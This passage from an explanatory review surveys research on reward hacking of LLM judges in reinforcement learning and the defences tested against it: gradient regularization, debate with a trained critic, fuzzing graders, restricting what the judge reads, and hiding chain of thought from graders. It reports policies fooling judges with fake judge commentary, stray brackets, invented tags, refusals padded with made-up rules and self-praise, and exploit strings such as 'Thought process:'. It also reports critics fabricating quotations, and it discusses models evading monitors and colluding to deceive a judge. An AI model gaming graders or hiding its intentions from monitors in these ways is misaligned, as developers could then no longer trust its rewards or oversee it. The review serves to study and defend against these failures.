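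Li and colleagues also did not test repeated hardening, in which developers attack the hardened judge, retrain it on the attacks that worked, and attack again. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues used such a loop to repair programs, each further set of rounds helped less and many attacks still succeeded. A judge might have no weaknesses left after a few rounds, or each repair might create new ones, as the fifty strings did for Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues' evidence for hardening so far covers only one judge, used with one small policy for 500 steps.

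### Steering the policy away from narrow peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the judge as it is and change how the policy learns from it. At each step, training computes a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises its expected reward fastest. The length of the gradient measures how steeply the reward rises in that direction. Ordinary training maximises the expected reward J(φ), where φ stands for the policy's weights. *Gradient regularization* instead maximises

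J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where ‖∇J(φ)‖ is the length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty draws the policy towards behaviour whose reward is high but also flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

The idea is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judge might give full marks to a wrong answer only if it ends with a certain pattern of brackets. A slightly different pattern earns nothing, so the reward drops sharply on every side. A correct solution can be worded in many ways and still earn its reward, so its peak is broader.

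Ackermann and colleagues make this precise for a simplified case. They assume that the true rewards of two answers differ by at most L times the distance between them, so answers at most δ apart have true rewards that differ by at most Lδ. If the judge's scores for two such answers differ by more than Lδ, at least one score must be wrong. The team proves that the more often a policy writes pairs with this excessive score gap, the larger the judge's error on that policy's answers must be. They also show, under further assumptions, that a flatter peak makes these pairs rarer.

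The penalty requires a second gradient, computed at slightly shifted weights, but this adds little to the training time. In one experiment, the second gradient lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds per step.

In the experiments with an LLM judge, the team trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K. The judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy solved. The figures for the 0.5B policy after training are averages of three runs.

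| Training method | 0.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, LLM judge | 0.5B policy, rule-based grader | 1.5B policy, rule-based grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. The judge's scores rose while accuracy fell, and policies wrote extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization prevented this and worked better than the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The judge was still worse than a correct grader, since the same method with a rule-based grader gave a further 8 points for the larger policy and 15 for the smaller.

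In the unpenalised runs, the length of the gradient also rose as the hacking began. This rise could serve as a warning where developers have no correct answers to check against, though Ackermann and colleagues caution against relying on it. An exploit on a broad, flat peak in the reward would give no warning, and gradient regularisation might favour it. They did not see this happen and know of no reward with such a peak.

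Gradient regularization may not rescue a policy that has already collapsed onto an empty answer. If the judge always accepts that answer, every sample gets the same reward, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Regularization might still keep a policy from reaching this state, since the reward could rise steeply on the way there.

The proof also does not cover language models. It assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true rewards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The judge still accepts the same wrong answers, but the method gives the policy less incentive to produce some of them. The evidence that the method works on language models therefore comes from experiments, and those with LLM judges used small policies on one set of arithmetic problems.

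### Training a critic alongside the policy

A second measure that leaves the judge's weights unchanged is to help the judge find mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward). A solver answers a mathematics problem, and a critic reads the solution and argues against it. The judge reads the solution and the critique, then decides whether the solver's final answer is correct.

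A single policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It ruled eight times on each exchange, and the solver's reward r was the share of verdicts in the solver's favour. The critic received 1 − r, so if six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic.

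The team used problems with known answers to measure real accuracy, but did not show the judge those answers. On its own, the judge solved only about 67% of the problems.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising.

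With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap, or two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot know when to stop a run before accuracy declines.

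The critic had to learn along with the solver. In preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Unlike a one-off repair, a critic trained this way can improve as the policy does, which is the main reason to hope that debate's protection would last with more capable policies.

However, the critic is also rewarded for writing text that persuades the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The team therefore limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably hack the judge unless something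 restrains it. They acknowledge that a short limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. They cite a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics exploited the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy considerably, almost to the level of the stronger judge with no reply. A debate can therefore compensate for some weakness in the judge, though the solver used its reply partly to answer the critic in emphatic capital letters.

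Debate also depends on the two roles remaining opponents. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two models with bad intentions could cooperate to deceive the judge, and that the method assumes training starts before any such intentions exist. In one test, the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

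Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to hack that judge, which supports their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. They offer debate as a possible safeguard. The positive results cover only one family of models on competition mathematics. On tasks with no definite answer, a persuasive falsehood may be much harder for the judge to recognise.

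### Testing a grader before training

Developers can also look for a grader's mistakes before any policy can learn them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with *fuzzing*, a standard software-testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs. Ray tests each grader alongside a stricter version of it. Any answer that the original accepts and the stricter version rejects is a possible exploit for a person to examine.

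Ray applied the method to rule-based verifiers with deliberate bugs. One verifier, which took the first number in a response as the answer, accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but then tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. A developer can use such results to decide which repairs are worth making.

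The bugs were easy to find from the verdicts alone. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that tried ready-made answers found an exploit in the mathematics grader within two attempts. A simple learning program, which only adjusted how often it chose each of these answers, reached an average reward of 97%, although just 17% of its answers were correct.

He also tested math-verify, a widely available tool for checking mathematical answers. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value in their prose without giving it as a properly marked final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers, although it could read fewer formats.

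A false-positive rate of zero in this kind of test can be misleading. A tool for checking structured data rejected all 80 wrong inputs, but only because it could not read any of them, so the result does not measure its ability to detect errors. Ray also stresses that a rate of zero applies only to the answers he generated. After his program spent one round altering the successful exploits and trying again, every case it generated fooled the buggy graders. He did not test an LLM judge or train a language model.

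The same approach is harder to apply to a judge. Developers have no stricter version they can trust, so they must collect answers already known to be wrong, as Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues did. Lyu, Zhao and Qin's exposure measure shows which of those answers a particular policy is likely to write. When a test reveals a mistake, developers have to retrain the judge or change its prompt and then test it again, because they can't add a line of code that rules out the whole class of mistakes.

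With a program as simple as the domino grader, developers can confirm from the code, and not just from tests, that no wrong answer passes. This holds for any policy, as long as the stored answer is correct and the program runs as written.

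## Restricting what the judge reads

The domino grader can give this guarantee because it accepts only digits. Most LLM judges read far more, so developers could try to protect a judge by having a program cut down the policy's output before the judge reads it. The program treats every output the same way, so its effect does not weaken as the policy becomes more capable. But the remaining text may still mislead the judge, and the program may discard correct work.

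### From the full output to a single value

The table lists five options, from the most text to the least.

| What reaches the grader | Can developers specify the wrongly accepted set? | What the grader can no longer assess or recognise |
|---|---|---|
| The full output, including reasoning | No | Nothing |
| The output without its reasoning | No | How the policy reached its answer |
| An extracted final answer | No | Proofs, essays and explanations |
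| A value in a fixed format, read by a judge | Yes, if the format allows few enough values to test | Correct answers that do not fit the format |
| A value compared by a program | Yes, from the code | Equivalent forms that the rules miss |

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that sets coding agents 60 software tasks. Its judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads each agent's transcript, code and final report before ruling on a hidden list of criteria. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt, 203 concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it reported that the labelling was fixed while known problems remained. A judge that read only the code would not have seen the false claim.

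Extracting a final answer works for a sum, but not for a proof, because the question already states the conclusion, or for an essay, which has no final answer. A fixed format also excludes some correct answers. For example, an answer of 1/3 cannot be given exactly if the grader requires a decimal number.

A program that compares values will reject correct answers that its rules don't cover. Zhao and colleagues tested math-verify, the mathematics checker that Ray also examined, on VerifyBench. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 95.7% for o1 and 94.5% for their retrained 7B judge. VerifyBench also includes multiple-choice answers and answers in words, so part of the gap probably comes from answers that a mathematics checker was not built to handle.

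Rules for comparing text can reject good answers and accept bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automated systems that rewrite prompts to raise their scores, mostly for reviewing contracts. One grader checked whether an agent had quoted the right passage by dividing the number of distinct words shared by the quotation and the reference passage by the number that appeared in either. A quotation passed at 0.5 or above. Agents that sensibly quoted only the operative sentence often failed. An agent that quoted 15 of a reference passage's 40 distinct words would score 0.375, while one that copied the whole passage but left out its only "not" would score 0.975 and pass. But anyone who reads this rule can work out which wrong answers pass.

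For an LLM judge, developers can get a complete list of the wrong answers it accepts only by testing every possible input. Suppose a program forwards only whole numbers from 0 to 999 to a judge of the domino problem, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. Developers can run the judge on all 1,000 numbers and record which wrong ones it accepts. No policy, however capable, can get any other wrong number accepted. But developers who can do this don't need the judge, because a one-line program can compare the number with the correct answer, 89, and make no mistakes.

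A judge is useful when correct answers take too many forms for a program to recognise, so there are usually also too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a limit of 20 tokens still allows 10^100 full-length submissions. A limit of one token would allow only 100,000, but it would exclude most useful answers and still allow a single colon.

Developers could keep some of a language model's flexibility by using it only to translate. The model would see the policy's answer, but neither the question nor the reference answer, and rewrite it in a fixed format, turning "one half" into 0.5. A program would then do the comparison. An empty answer would give the model nothing to translate, and it would have no reference answer to copy. However, the policy could repeat the question in its output, and the model might solve it and report its own result. This set-up might therefore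 make the judge harder to fool, but it would not give capability-independent protection. (This is an inference from how judges have failed, not an experimental result.)

### What a required box would have stopped

A small change to the extraction step might have prevented the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues observed. Models solving math problems commonly put their final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. In these experiments, a program passed the judge the contents of the last non-empty box, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there was no box. None of the 14 planted exploits contained a box, so all of them, including "Thought process:", reached the judge unchanged.

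Suppose the program had rejected every response without a non-empty box. Lyu and colleagues did not test this rule, so its effects have to be inferred. It would have rejected every exploit they counted, because their definitions excluded responses with a non-empty box.

Restricting the judge to boxed answers would probably have caused it to reject few correct responses. When the team checked 200 responses by hand, they found that their answer checker had misgraded five, all correct answers without a box. Its error rate was about 0.3% after weighting for how the sample was drawn. A policy that boxed its answers less often would lose more reward at first, though training would probably teach it to box them.

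The rule would not have made the judge itself more robust. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. If a policy put those words in a box, the program would extract them and the judge would receive the same text. A policy could also box "True" or a claim that the answer is correct. A lone "{" might be harder to box, because braces also mark where the box begins and ends.

Requiring a box therefore lowers an exploit's propensity but not its FPR. The lower propensity could still help a lot. If a policy boxed "Thought process:" once in 10,000 responses, the exploit's exposure would be 256 × 0.0001 × 0.86, or about 0.02 rewards per step, so the policy would receive one reward for it about every 45 steps. In the main runs, policies exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

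But a policy can stop boxing its answers when the reward favours it. As a check on their method, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every unboxed answer, and a policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. This does not show that a policy would discover boxed exploits, because leaving out a box is easier than putting an exploit inside one. A longer run would give a policy more chances to try other forms, though.

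Requiring a whole number inside the box would have stopped all 14 exploits, boxed or not. Every problem had a whole-number answer, so this rule would not have excluded any correct answer boxed in that form. The judge would then only have had to compare two whole numbers. Lyu and colleagues already had a program that did this, and they used it to measure the policy's real accuracy. They needed an LLM judge only because they were studying how policies exploit one.

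### Hiding the policy's reasoning

In reinforcement learning guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends a much looser restriction. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer.

OpenAI's stated aim is to keep models from learning to evade monitors, which read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, rather than to protect the grader. If the reward depended on the reasoning, a policy could get a higher reward by writing reasoning that looked good, whatever it was doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. A monitor can catch that model more easily than one that leaves the intention out.

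OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of its recent models during some of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

Hiding the reasoning may incidentally protect a judge, since it removes what is often the longest part of the output. But the policy still chooses the length and wording of its final answer. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained put their refusals, invented rules and self-praise in the answer itself, so hiding any separate reasoning would not have stopped them. Hiding the reasoning also removes evidence that could help a judge tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

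Developers can limit what the grader reads and still let a separate monitor read everything, including the reasoning, and raise alarms. As long as those alarms do not affect the reward, training does not directly teach the policy to mislead the monitor. If developers turned the alarms into penalties, the policy could earn more reward by avoiding detection.

### Changing the prompt around the policy's text

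Other measures change the rest of the judge's prompt or the order in which the judge works. They leave the policy's text intact, so they cannot give capability-independent protection, but some make particular exploits much less effective.

One such measure removes the question, so the judge sees only the submission and the reference answer. The table shows how often, on average, two judges accepted Zhao and colleagues' ten empty answers with and without the question.

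| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

These are large improvements for such a simple change, especially on mathematics, but some weaknesses remain that the averages don't show. When they were not shown the question, Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it on 62.4% of the open-ended NaturalReasoning questions.

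Results from Lyu and colleagues also show that removing the question is not enough. Four of their seven judges never saw the question, yet each accepted at least one exploit string on more than a third of the problems. These judges could still grade ordinary answers. The team measured accuracy for three of them, only on problems with whole-number answers, and found balanced accuracies between 93% and 99%.

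Outside mathematics, a judge may need the question to recognise a correct answer. If the reference answer to a multiple-choice question is "B" and the policy writes "copper", the judge needs the question to check whether option B is copper. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects.

Another approach is to have the judge write its criteria from the question alone, then apply them to each answer. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes this as a remedy for *principle drift*, the tendency of a judge that has already read an answer to write criteria that favour it. Policies learn to exploit this tendency with flashy or evasive answers. The paper reports that writing the criteria first made training more stable and produced better answers on creative writing,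 safety and reasoning tasks.

Writing the criteria before the judge reads the answer should help against a policy that invents a rule and asks to be marked by it, because the criteria are already set. But the judge still reads the invented rule when it scores the answer, and it may apply good criteria too leniently. Liu and colleagues gave one of their 14B judges a rubric for each request, and policies still learned to exploit it.

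The judge may also write poor criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models' scoring barely improved when they used criteria they had written themselves. Keeping only the criteria that had led to correct scores improved scoring significantly, but developers can do this only where they already know the correct scores. The experiment also measured accuracy on ordinary answers, not robustness.

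Developers can also put tags around the policy's text to separate it from the judge's instructions. Heiner and colleagues list this among the safeguards in sudo L7, alongside measures that isolate the grader. The tags are meant to neutralise any output that imitates the grading prompt, but Heiner and colleagues do not report testing them. When Liu and colleagues marked where each answer began and ended, their reference judge still accepted the refusals.

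A developer could make tags harder to forge by generating a new random label for each answer. The policy could not guess the closing tag to make its praise look like a separate message. But the judge would still read the praise and might give it weight.

Finally, developers can constrain what the judge writes. In one of the systems that Wahi describes, a judge scored the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions failed to improve on the original agreement with the reference scores. The next change kept the scoring criteria the same but had the judge write its explanation before its score instead of after. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

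That is a gain of only five directories over the previous round and three over the original prompt, which reached 46.3%. A language model also produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. So the evidence that the new order improves accuracy is suggestive at best, and it does not address robustness. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted more empty answers when it reasoned first.

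A fixed output format has the narrower use of keeping a garbled reply from becoming a reward. In an early version of Wahi's system, the program that rewrote the judge's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the system adopted the broken prompt. Counting an unreadable reply as a rejection, as Lyu and colleagues did, prevents this, but the judge can still give a wrong YES in the correct format.

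### Letting a program overrule the judge

When a program can check only part of a task, developers can combine it with a judge. Wahi argues that the program's rejection should always override the judge's approval. An output then passes only if both accept it, so a policy that can make the judge accept anything still has to pass the program's check.

It matters whether the rules or the judge has the final say. Huang and colleagues' hybrid grader gave it to the judge, which rechecked answers that the rules had rejected. An answer passed if either accepted it, so the policy only had to fool the judge, and it learned to do so. Their design recovers correct answers that the rules miss, while Wahi's gives up those answers for protection. In sudo L7, the judge receives test results as evidence and makes the final decision. It can therefore disregard a faulty test, but a misleading report might also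 persuade it to accept faulty code.

The program must also check the output itself, not just a judge's score. In another of Wahi's systems, a judge favoured certain keywords when comparing an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The program that rewrote the agent's instructions learned to make the agent put these keywords in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. A mechanical rule that kept any change raising this pass rate would have kept the keyword instructions.

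When the program checks the output directly, the protection is capability-independent, but only for the property it checks. A program could count the words in a response to the request for an essay of at least 350 words and reject anything shorter, regardless of the judge's verdict. A refusal padded to 350 words would pass that check, and only the judge would determine whether it was an essay.
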